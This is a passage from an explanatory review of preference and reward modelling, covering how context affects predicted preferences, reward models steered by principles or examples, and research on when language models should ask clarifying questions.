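Δ − Δ̂ = sum of p(z | x) × (Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)) + sum of Δ̂(z) × (p(z | x) − p̂(z | x))

The absolute value of a sum is never greater than the sum of the absolute values, so

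|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ sum of p(z | x) × |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + sum of |Δ̂(z)| × |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|

The first sum is the error in predicting preferences when the context is known. The second is the error in inferring the context. A mistake about a context counts for more if the model scores one response much higher than the other in that context.

Suppose 60% of the people who send the PostgreSQL prompt want a description and 40% want a simulation. The description is 2 points better for the first group and 2 points worse for the second, so the true average difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 points. A model that estimates the differences as 1.5 and −1.5, and the shares as 80% and 20%, gets 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9 points, an error of 0.5. The upper limit on the error is 1.1, with 0.5 from prediction and 0.6 from inference. The actual error is smaller because mistakes in opposite directions partly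 cancel.

If the user has one definite context c and the model guesses ĉ, the limit becomes

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The last term is zero if the wrong context gives the same score difference as the right one. A context therefore needs to include only the facts that affect the comparison. For example, someone comparing two answers to a database question doesn't need to know where the user lives.

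The result means that if a model predicts preferences accurately once it has the right context, the remaining problem is to find that context. It doesn't prove that inferring a context first is better than predicting preferences directly. Ordinary reward modelling is the special case with no context, where the inference error is zero and all the error is in prediction. Adding a context lowers the limit on total error only if it reduces the prediction error by more than the inference error it introduces.

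### How specific a context should be

At the other extreme, the context could be "The preferred response is B". Predicting the preference would then be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as working out the best answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that there is a smooth trade-off between these extremes. More specific contexts make preferences easier to predict, but are harder to infer from the prompt.

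Their results support the first half of this trade-off. A reward model they trained to use context matched 98.5% of the labels when the context was a one-sentence criterion for a good response, 96.2% when it described the user's situation, and 80.3% when it was a general profile of the user. Some of the drop to 80.3% probably comes from the labels, which GPT-4 Turbo assigned by predicting each user's choice. When GPT-4 Turbo later scored the same responses one at a time with the same profiles, it matched only 73.8% of its own labels. The experiments don't compare how hard it is to infer the three kinds of context, so the second half of the trade-off remains a conjecture.

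### Pairs that reverse when the context changes

Pitis and colleagues created the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets to test whether models take context into account. The datasets contain over 20,000 items, each with a prompt, two responses, a context and a preference. The items come in pairs that share a prompt and responses but have different contexts, which lead to opposite preferences. One of the prompts asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza.

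A model that ignores the context can only score 50%, so anything above that must come from using the context. An earlier dataset, Preference Bench, also includes criteria with its items, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a model uses context. One reward model matched 89.4% of the dataset's labels without seeing the criteria and 91.5% with them.

RPR states each context both as a criterion and as a scenario. For the pineapple essay, one criterion is whether it covers nutritional facts and history, and the matching scenario describes a student with a nutrition project. The other criterion is whether it covers the topping's economic impact, and its scenario describes a student entering a business competition. Scenarios are harder to use because the model has to work out what each student would want from the essay.

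### What context added in 2024

The models that Pitis and colleagues tested are now old, but the pattern in their results is still informative. The table shows how often each model matched the labels on 1,000 pairs of RPR items. The last column is for Multifaceted Bench, another team's dataset, in which the context is a system prompt.

| Model | RPR, no context | RPR, criterion | RPR, scenario | Multifaceted Bench, with context |
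|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 52% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| Mistral reward model (7 billion) | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| People (100 samples per version) | – | 97% | 95% | – |

Fine-tuning on about 34,000 examples from the RPR training data and a general preference dataset raised accuracy by 21 points on scenarios and 11 points on Multifaceted Bench. The gain on Multifaceted Bench suggests that the model learned something about using context that also applies to material it hadn't trained on.

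The models did not reliably follow unusual instructions. When the context called for bad examples and higher ratings for poor responses, a model that followed it should have reversed most of its usual choices. On real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo still matched the users' original choices 39% of the time. The Mistral reward model matched them 65% of the time before fine-tuning and 52% after.

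### Inferring a profile from past choices

One context can be reused across prompts. Pitis and colleagues invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo label the RPR test pairs as each of them would. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a profile of a user from a small number of that user's choices, and the fine-tuned reward model used the profile as context to predict the user's other choices.

| Choices used to write the profile | Average accuracy |
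|---|---|
| None (no profile) | 52.8% |
| 2 | 63.7% |
| 8 | 69.6% |
| 32 | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

Two choices brought 40% of the improvement that the true profile brought, and 32 brought 85%. Pitis and colleagues conclude that 16 to 32 choices capture most of the benefit. But the result varied between the five users, and for one of them, 32 choices brought only about half of the possible improvement.

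The largest gains were for two users whose preferences conflicted with the model's defaults. Without a profile, the model predicted their choices correctly 31% and 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With profiles based on 32 choices, it reached 76% for both. A reward model shared across all users would systematically mispredict the choices of users like these.

### Reward models that follow written criteria

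Later reward models can judge responses by a standard given in an instruction. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that takes a principle as input, such as a preference for concise language without jargon, and then writes out its reasoning, scores the responses and ranks them. They tested it on 50 principles that were not in its training data. The correct rankings came from agreement among four language models, and two people checked each ranking.

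Older reward models, which give each response a single score, ranked 63% to 71% of pairs correctly on this test. The new model reached 81.9%, close to the 82.5% of GPT-4.1, a much more general model. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy fell to 67.4%. It stayed well above 50% because a response that follows a principle well is often better in other ways too. The test is therefore less strict than RPR, where general quality doesn't help a model pick the right response.

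Giving a model raw information about the user works less well. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of responses in which one meets a particular user's stated needs and the other was deliberately written not to. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject.

That figure shows how often a generally good answer is also the one this user needed, not how well models use context. For their main results, Ma and colleagues left out the user's profile, a selection of the user's past questions, because adding it made standard reward models less accurate. The rejected responses were also slightly worse in general. People rated their helpfulness at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones, so models had some basis for choosing between them without knowing the user.

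### Reward models that learn from examples

Some users will find it easier to choose between responses than to describe what they want. A reward model can take a few of their choices as context and apply the same standard to a new pair.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a model that assigns each response a utility and a confidence. The difference between two responses' utilities determines the probability that one is preferred, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the confidence values indicate how much evidence supports that probability. A training penalty discourages confident predictions but weakens as the number of examples grows.

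The model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the number of examples rose from 1 to 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% without any examples, so the model's advantage is flexibility more than accuracy. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels on all the examples, so that they favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed the reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy. Reversing only some of the examples shifted its choices roughly in proportion. With 64 examples, the share of choices that followed the reversed standard was, on average, within 8 percentage points of the share of reversed examples.

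Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran another experiment in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. They put simulated users' past choices into the prompts of smaller reward models, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that the examples described users with exactly opposite tastes. The models still made the same prediction in 86% of the cases they had originally got right.

On one dataset, adding the examples did raise accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models learned shortcuts, such as recognising users by the questions they asked, instead of which kinds of response each user preferred.

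Their remedy turns each example into a small change to the model's weights:

new weights = old weights + η × v × (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction associated with higher rewards, and η sets the size of the update. The update raises the scores of responses that resemble the chosen one and lowers the scores of those that resemble the rejected one. Swapping the labels reverses the update. With this method, the models changed 78% of their originally correct predictions after the labels were swapped, up from 14%, and accuracy on new pairs in the same dataset rose to 75%.

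The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Hong and colleagues used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, while Wang, Zhao and colleagues used models with 0.5 and 1 billion. A set of examples that all favour harmful answers is also easier to interpret than a simulated user's subtler preferences. Developers who steer a reward model with examples can run the label swap to check whether it is learning from the choices.

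Some models may also be limited in what they can learn from choices alone. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can't always recover a new person's preferences, even from unlimited examples. The network averages the differences between chosen and rejected responses and applies one fixed linear formula to the result. But choice rates level off near 100% as a preference gets stronger, and no single linear formula can correct for that for everyone.

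Response times can help because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sun and colleagues tested this on the food choices of 42 people. With 16 examples, adding response times raised accuracy for people outside the training group from 63.1% to 70.5%. But their proof covers only their simplified network. Standard Bradley-Terry fitting can also recover the strength of preferences from choices alone, if there are enough of them and they are slightly inconsistent.

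### Contexts that a model wrote

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts and responses in RPR, so the datasets may not reflect what real users want. They may also be too easy, because a model could often find the right answer by matching words. For example, the nutrition scenario and the essay that suits it both mention nutrition and history. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that they avoided invalid items by making the preferences easy to judge. They also acknowledge that the data are mostly in English and lack longer conversations.

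People agreed with the intended preference in at least 95% of a small sample, and the benefits of fine-tuning carried over to Multifaceted Bench, although a model also wrote that dataset. Better evidence comes from RewardBench, where the researchers wrote a context for each category of test, much as a developer might write a system prompt. Adding these contexts raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 83.8% to 87.1%. This modest gain depended on the researchers knowing what each category was for.

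### Contexts that may not be the user's

A more serious problem is that a plausible context may be false. Chatbot Arena doesn't record why people asked their questions, so Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess a context from each prompt and its two responses. The fine-tuned model correctly predicted 77.2% of users' choices without these guesses and 78.1% with them, a difference that could easily be chance on 1,000 comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo improved more, from 72.0% to 77.1%.

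They then showed GPT-4 which response the user had chosen before it wrote the context, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose to 90.9%. Some of that increase probably comes from contexts that revealed the chosen response, so it overstates how much the user's real context would help. Still, the increase suggests that inferring the context is the harder of the two steps.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a similar result for written principles. Principles that models wrote for themselves barely improved their judgments. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to the correct answer, accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 75.9% with unfiltered principles to 77.8% for one model, and from 64.0% to 68.0% for another. This filtering is not possible in ordinary use, where the correct answer is unknown.

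An invented context does less harm in training data than when a model answers a real person. The judgment "if the user wants a simulation, the second response is better" can be correct even if the person who typed the PostgreSQL prompt wanted a description. The reward model can learn from it how to judge responses in that context, but not how common the context is. Pitis and colleagues therefore suggest spending some of the labelling budget on contexts and training a separate model to infer them. Invented contexts are a problem for that second model, because it would learn what the writer imagined instead of what users typically want.

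Even a true fact about the user can be the wrong context for a request. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight recent models a stored preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which called for using the preference. In one example, a user with a stored preference for hand-brewed single-origin coffee wants a recommendation at a market stall. The user has plenty of credit in one situation and only enough for coffee from a self-serve urn in the other.

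When the models chose from four ready-made replies, they picked a suitable one in both situations for between 24% of pairs (Grok 4.6) and 66% (Claude Opus 5). When they wrote their own replies, an LLM judge found both suitable for only 4% to 18% of pairs. They usually failed by applying the preference in both situations. For example, when credit was short, Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee from the list, but in its own reply it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop.

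The models did better at choosing from a list, which is closer to a reward model's job, though Lu and colleagues caution that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. A stricter prompt that separated whether a preference was true from whether it applied raised GPT-6 Astra's success at writing suitable replies from 18% to 27%. A profile based on 32 past choices could also lead a model to use a true preference where it doesn't apply.

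### The limits of longer specifications

No prompt can cover everything its author cares about, and longer prompts create other problems. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compiled 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They included different subsets of the requirements in prompts and checked how often the responses met each requirement.

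In 41.1% of cases, models satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They were good at guessing formatting requirements (70.7%), but much worse at requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather (22.9%). Their default behaviour can also change without notice. After an update, one version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim. Such large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

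Stating every requirement in the prompt did not solve the problem. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt contained 19 requirements, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3, a smaller model, met them 79.7% of the time. Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim and following other formatting rules. Models failed to meet others for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's success rate at using analogies and examples fell by 81 percentage points.

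Yang and colleagues used an automated method to search for the best subset of requirements to include in the prompt. This raised average accuracy across all the requirements, stated or not, by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Another automated method reworded and reorganised the prompts and raised accuracy by 5.8%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both date from 2024, and newer models can probably handle longer lists, but better instruction-following won't remove conflicts between requirements.

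These experiments were about writing responses. Comparing them may be easier in one respect, because a judge can check requirements one at a time, while a writer has to satisfy them all at once. Yang and colleagues scored their own experiment this way, and their automated checks agreed with people 95.6% of the time. When each response meets a requirement that the other misses, the judge still has to decide which is better, so a useful context also needs to indicate what matters most. Yu and colleagues found that their reward model was more accurate when a principle ranked its goals and set out clear rules for applying them.

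## Asking the user what was meant and rating the outcome

Only the person who typed an unclear prompt knows what they wanted. A model can find out by asking, but models seldom do. One likely reason is that raters compare a finished answer with a clarifying question, and the finished answer looks better. Raters could instead answer the question, see the final reply and judge that. In simulations, this taught models to ask better questions but hardly helped them decide when to ask. In a study with real users, a model trained to ask got better results from fewer user answers. In another study, people who had answered questions were more willing to accept replies that contained mistakes.

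### Why raters pass over questions

A clarifying question avoids the risk that a model infers the wrong context, and can bring up details users wouldn't have thought to mention. For example, someone who says they like reading about tennis might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) compared ways of learning people's preferences in a study of 388 participants. Some spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions about, for example, which articles they like to read, while others wrote a paragraph of instructions. GPT-4 then predicted each person's choices on new cases. The answers to its questions were often more informative than the written instructions, and participants said that answering took less effort.

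Ordinary preference labels give a model little reason to ask what the user meant. Suppose one response to "Pretend you are a postgresql server" asks whether the user wants a description or a simulation, and another describes the server. Raters who assume the user wants a description will prefer the second response, because it already provides one. If 60% of raters assume this, the question loses the vote even if all the other raters prefer it. Some of them may not, since a question looks like less work than a full answer to the wrong request. Raters also can't see what the model would have done with the user's reply.

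Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models tend to assume one interpretation and answer. They propose that raters judge a clarifying question by the conversation that follows it.

### Double-turn labels

Their method, which they call double-turn preference labelling, works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt, some of them direct answers and some clarifying questions.
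2. Each rater answers every clarifying question according to what they take the prompt to mean.
3. The model uses that reply to write a final answer for that rater.
4. The rater checks whether the final answer is the one they wanted, and judges the direct answers in the same way.
5. The researchers pool the verdicts and rank the responses by the share of raters who got what they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer ranks higher because it saves the user a turn.

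A prompt about football illustrates this. GPT-4 and Gemini each answered using one meaning of "football". Only one of two possible clarifying questions distinguishes the meanings users had in mind.

Suppose three of five raters mean soccer and two mean American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies three of them. The good question ranks first because it satisfies all five, provided the model then answers correctly for both sports. After the other question, the model still has to guess the sport. If it guesses soccer, it also satisfies three raters, and the tie rule ranks the direct answer higher.

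In an ordinary comparison, a rater who means soccer would probably vote for the direct answer over the clarifying question. With double-turn labels, that rater gets the right answer whether the model answers directly or asks first, and so no longer votes against the question. Raters who read a prompt differently can also approve the same response instead of outvoting one another.

However, the ranking doesn't reflect how small the benefit is. If 19 in 20 raters mean soccer, the good question still wins by 100% to 95%, and a model that learns this will ask 19 in 20 users a needless question. Deducting a fixed amount for each question would prevent that.

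Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated the users in their experiment instead of using human raters. They took existing datasets in which people had listed the correct answers to a question, and treated each answer as one user's. A language model received the question and that user's answer, then wrote the user's reply to the clarifying question. They used GPT-4 for this role in testing and a different simulator in training, so that the model being trained wouldn't adapt to GPT-4's way of replying.

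Since every listed answer counts as one user, a rare reading has as much weight as a common one. A direct answer to a question with two readings can satisfy at most half of the simulated users, even if nearly everyone who types the question means the same thing. This makes asking the user what they meant look more valuable than it would be in practice.

### Results on AmbigQA

The test set came from AmbigQA, a dataset of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators had marked 1,172 of the 1,960 test questions as ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. The other 788 had one answer.

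The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it found. When a model asked a question first, each final answer also had to be right for the user who received it. All three base models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
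| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained with double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained with double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn labels added 4 to 6 points over the ordinary reward model, which was trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. Both methods ranked only clarifying questions in this part of the experiment, so the result shows that single-turn preferences are a poor guide to which question to ask. This comparison didn't test whether those preferences discourage asking at all, although that seems likely.

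The gain also probably didn't come entirely from learning what users meant. Double-turn labels beat the ordinary reward model by about 7 points for each base model on questions with only one answer, compared with 3 to 5 points on ambiguous questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the user's intent is clear.

A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the simulated user knew the answer and could give hints. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still narrow the possibilities. Real people who ask a factual question usually don't know the answer, so they can't give such hints.

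### Deciding when to ask

A model that always asks would soon annoy its users. Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained versions that could either ask or answer, and checked the Llama 2 version's decisions against the annotators' labels. It chose to ask roughly 56% of the time, and its decisions matched the labels for 53.7% of questions, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate of asking. A separate model trained only to predict when to ask reached 59.0%.

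Even that result isn't impressive. About 60% of the test questions were ambiguous, so a model that asked a clarifying question every time would have matched the labels at least as often.

The labels may be a slightly unfair standard, since a small model might benefit from asking for clarification when a question is clear but it can't answer it, or from not asking when it couldn't use the reply. The model scored 61.9% on a measure that took into account whether its direct answer would have been right, compared with 55.4% for random choices and 57.7% for the separate predictor. It had apparently learned something about when asking would help it, but very little about whether the prompt was ambiguous.

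### LLM judges and unfinished answers

An LLM judge that scores one reply at a time has the same problem as a rater in an ordinary comparison. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues took underspecified prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, and had an LLM judge score replies to them out of 10. Replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48, while replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

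A developer who tunes a model to raise such scores will train it not to ask clarifying questions. But the judge may be right to give these questions a lower average score. If a prompt has two readings that each take a sentence to answer, answering both is more helpful than asking which one the user meant. The prompts that led models to ask may also have been harder to answer well. A fairer comparison would let the user reply to the question and then score the final answer.

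The five losses in six WildBench cases point the same way, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the loss rate runs from 36% to almost 100%. The prompts were also chosen because they were unusually divisive, so they may not be typical of unclear prompts.

### Models that recognise ambiguity and answer anyway

Models often don't ask for clarification even when they can recognize that a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When they had to answer the same questions, even the models that asked most often requested clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

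These figures probably overstate the gap. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent skill at recognising ambiguity came from a tendency to label questions ambiguous whether or not they were. In the second test, the instructions told the models to answer the question, which does little to encourage them to ask for clarification. The models were also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

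Newer models behave much the same. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called VagueBench from real queries to a commercial assistant. They removed information from complete queries in two stages. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about economics first loses the word "summarize", which hides the task but keeps the details, and then becomes "Help me work on this article". Because the researchers know what they removed, they can check whether a model recovers it.

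| Model | Asks when the task is missing | Asks when the task and details are missing | Asks when nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Same model, told to ask when needed | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Same model, trained on the best dialogues | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
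| Same model, trained with a reward for information | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

When Qwen3.5-27B was instructed to ask clarifying questions, it asked far more of them, but nearly as often about complete queries as about vague ones. Training taught it to distinguish the two kinds of query, and most of that improvement came from imitating good dialogues.

The queries are easier to recognise as vague than most real ones because someone deliberately removed information from them. On AmbigQA, where the ambiguity is subtler, the trained model asked for clarification on only 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1.1% before training. The same training raised the rate for Gemma3-27B to 34.4%.

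### Rewarding a question for what it brings

Double-turn labels rate a clarifying question only by the final answer it leads to. If a conversation contains three questions, the label doesn't show which of them helped. Several methods from 2026 reward each question separately.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues map out many possible conversations before training. At each point, a strong model proposes several questions and a simulated user answers them. Each question earns a reward for the number of missing details the user's answer supplies, plus the average quality of the final responses that can follow, minus a small deduction for every turn. Training then favours the questions that scored higher than the alternatives at the same point.

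Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure the value of a user's reply by how much it helps a fixed copy of the model predict the correct answer:

information gain = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it)

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 90%, the gain is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. A reply that leaves the probability unchanged earns zero. To teach the model when to ask, the reward also includes a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous prompt and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear prompt.

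One study tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables. A typical ambiguous question asks for a figure without giving the year, when the table lists it for both 2018 and 2019. The trained model asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its answers scored an F1 of 0.795. Before this stage of training, it never asked for clarification and scored 0.581.

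Because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, a false-alarm rate of 26% means that most of the model's requests for clarification would be unnecessary. Out of 100 questions, it would request clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five requests would go to users who had already been clear.

A good question also has to be answerable. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model for software tasks that learned to ask for information that was important to the task and that the user could realistically provide. It matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, although an LLM judge did the scoring.

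### The price of a question and the price of a wrong guess

Every question takes some of the user's time, so its benefit has to outweigh that time. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, quantify this trade-off in a game where a model has to work out which item in a shop a customer means. The model gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses 1 point for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 points for each question it asks.

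If the model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing earns 2p − 1 points on average. Asking one question that resolves the ambiguity and then answering correctly earns 0.9 points, so asking is better whenever p is below 95%. If a prompt has two readings with probabilities of 60% and 40%, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, and asking would be better with any penalty below 0.8 points.

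Under these values, a wrong guess is 20 times as bad as a question. In a chat, a wrong guess is often much less serious. A user who wanted a PostgreSQL simulation and got a description will notice at once and say so, which takes about as much effort as answering a question.

Let c be the cost to the user of answering a question and w the cost of a wrong guess. Asking pays if

c < (1 − p) × w

If a prompt has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, asking the user is better than guessing only when a wrong guess is more than 2.5 times as bad as a question. At 90% and 10%, a wrong guess has to be more than 10 times as bad. If a wrong guess is no worse than a question, the model should always guess, since the guess might be right.

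Asking the user is most worthwhile when a wrong guess would go unnoticed or be hard to undo. A user who asks about football may not realise that the answer is about the wrong sport. A model that works on a task for an hour before showing the result can waste far more of the user's time than one question would have taken.

When the answers are short, covering both readings will often take less effort overall than asking or guessing. It quickly becomes impractical when there are many readings or when each requires a lot of work.

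Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, measured how well existing models handle the trade-off. Their benchmark gives 1 point for working out the simulated user's intent and subtracts penalties for the length of the model's messages and for useless questions.

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each found the right intent about 79% of the time, but GPT-4.1 asked 1.2 questions on average and scored 0.66, while Llama 4 Scout asked 2.1 and scored 0.44. Compared with a reference strategy for the same conversations, Llama 4 Scout did barely better than a system that answers immediately, because its extra questions cancelled nearly all the benefit. The best model on this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro, achieved a little under half the possible improvement.

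When the simulated users gave vague or contradictory replies, Llama 4 Maverick still found the right intent about 77% of the time, but it needed up to 2.5 questions instead of 1.6. The benchmark's penalty for asking questions depends on how much the model writes, so it reflects the developer's computing costs as much as the user's effort. Researchers need to study real users to find out how much of a burden the questions are.

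### Fewer and better questions for real users

The best such evidence on training a model to ask comes from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines the value of a question as the expected value of the best result after hearing the answer, minus the same quantity without the answer. For example, a prompt might have a 60% chance of meaning one thing and a 40% chance of meaning another. If a result is worth 1 when it fits the user's intent and 0 when it doesn't, a question that settles which meaning was intended is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

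They applied the idea to image generation. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A small model, Qwen3-8B, asked a simulated user questions and then wrote a full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details and the trained model recovered 78%. Without questions, both recovered about 14%, so training had taught the model to ask better questions, not just to guess better.

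Real users may not answer every question, so the researchers trained another version with simulated users who could lose patience at any point. The researchers expected this version to learn to ask the most valuable questions first, but it showed no clear advantage. With impatient test users, it recovered 66% of the details, compared with 69% for the version trained with patient users.

They then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Everyone used both the trained and the untrained model without seeing the final descriptions the models wrote.

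| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity, final description to reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, generated image to photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained model, participants got about twice the improvement while answering fewer questions and taking less time. They had more to read and write, though, because each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17. The researchers suggest people stopped once they felt they had communicated enough. If so, patience depends on how useful the questions are, which could explain why training with users who quit at random didn't help.

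The study's similarity scores don't show whether people would have liked the results better. On one of the four measures, which compared the final description with the photograph, both assistants did slightly worse than the participant's own prompt. Participants also had the photograph in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted, unlike some people who type vague prompts.

The study also doesn't show when a model should ask, because the assistant asked a question every turn until the participant stopped. In the simulations, when the trained models could decide whether to keep asking, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details.

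### How answering questions affects judgment

Double-turn labelling relies on raters to judge the final reply after answering the model's questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that answering questions can change how carefully people check replies. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the others got a reply immediately. Two of every three replies broke one of the stated requirements. For example, a reply might respect a participant's wish to install the lock themselves but recommend one that would arrive after the deadline.

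| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct replies unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted replies with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Part of the increase in acceptance was intended, because people who were asked questions got replies that matched the preferences they had just stated, whereas the other group got options chosen at random. But a reply that breaks a requirement is wrong even if it fits the user's preferences. Acceptance rose by about as much for these faulty replies (13 points) as for correct ones (15 points), so people seem to have become more willing to accept any reply.

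The evidence that participants overlooked more mistakes after answering questions is weaker. They pointed out the mistake in 30% of faulty replies, compared with 38% when they weren't asked any questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was clearer within the group that answered questions, which pointed out 23% of the mistakes in parts of the decision the assistant had asked about and 37% in the part it hadn't. Participants may have checked the topics they were asked about less because they felt those were settled, or the personalised text may have looked right.

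Zhang, Knox and Choi avoided this problem because a program checked each final answer against the correct one. Human raters would have no single correct answer to check against for an open-ended request. If they become less critical after answering a question, double-turn labels will overstate the value of asking, just as single-turn labels probably understate it. To guard against this, one person could answer the question and another could check the final reply against the whole conversation. The second rater would know what the first had meant without having taken part in the exchange.

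## Whether raters agree more when they are given context

If unclear prompts make raters disagree, raters who know what the user wanted should agree more often. Malaviya and colleagues tested this by supplying context, and agreement rose by 3 to 9 percentage points among people and 3 to 11 among LLM judges. The increase is probably real, but some of it may come from the procedure, because people who saw the context also had to check each response against a list of requirements before choosing. Even with context, all three raters gave the same answer for only about a third of the pairs.

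### Writing and checking the contexts

The test used the 1,881 queries from the survey that three language models all classified as needing context. Each context is a set of follow-up questions with the user's answers. For a request for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, the questions cover the user's budget (economy, mid-range or luxury), preferred activities and travelling companions.

The same three models wrote the questions and the possible answers. For each query, Malaviya and colleagues chose one model's list at random and kept only the questions that all three models judged important. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question, so that the answers described one consistent user.

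Three people reviewed the contexts for each of 154 queries, with 251 reviewers in all. Majorities judged most of the questions important and found about 90% of the answer lists realistic, 80% diverse enough that each answer would call for a different response, and 75% complete. Nobody could check whether a context was true of the person who typed the query, but raters can agree using an invented context as long as they all see the same one.

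### Three settings and 2,700 ratings

The experiment compared three settings:

1. **No context.** The models answer the bare query, and raters see only the query and the responses.
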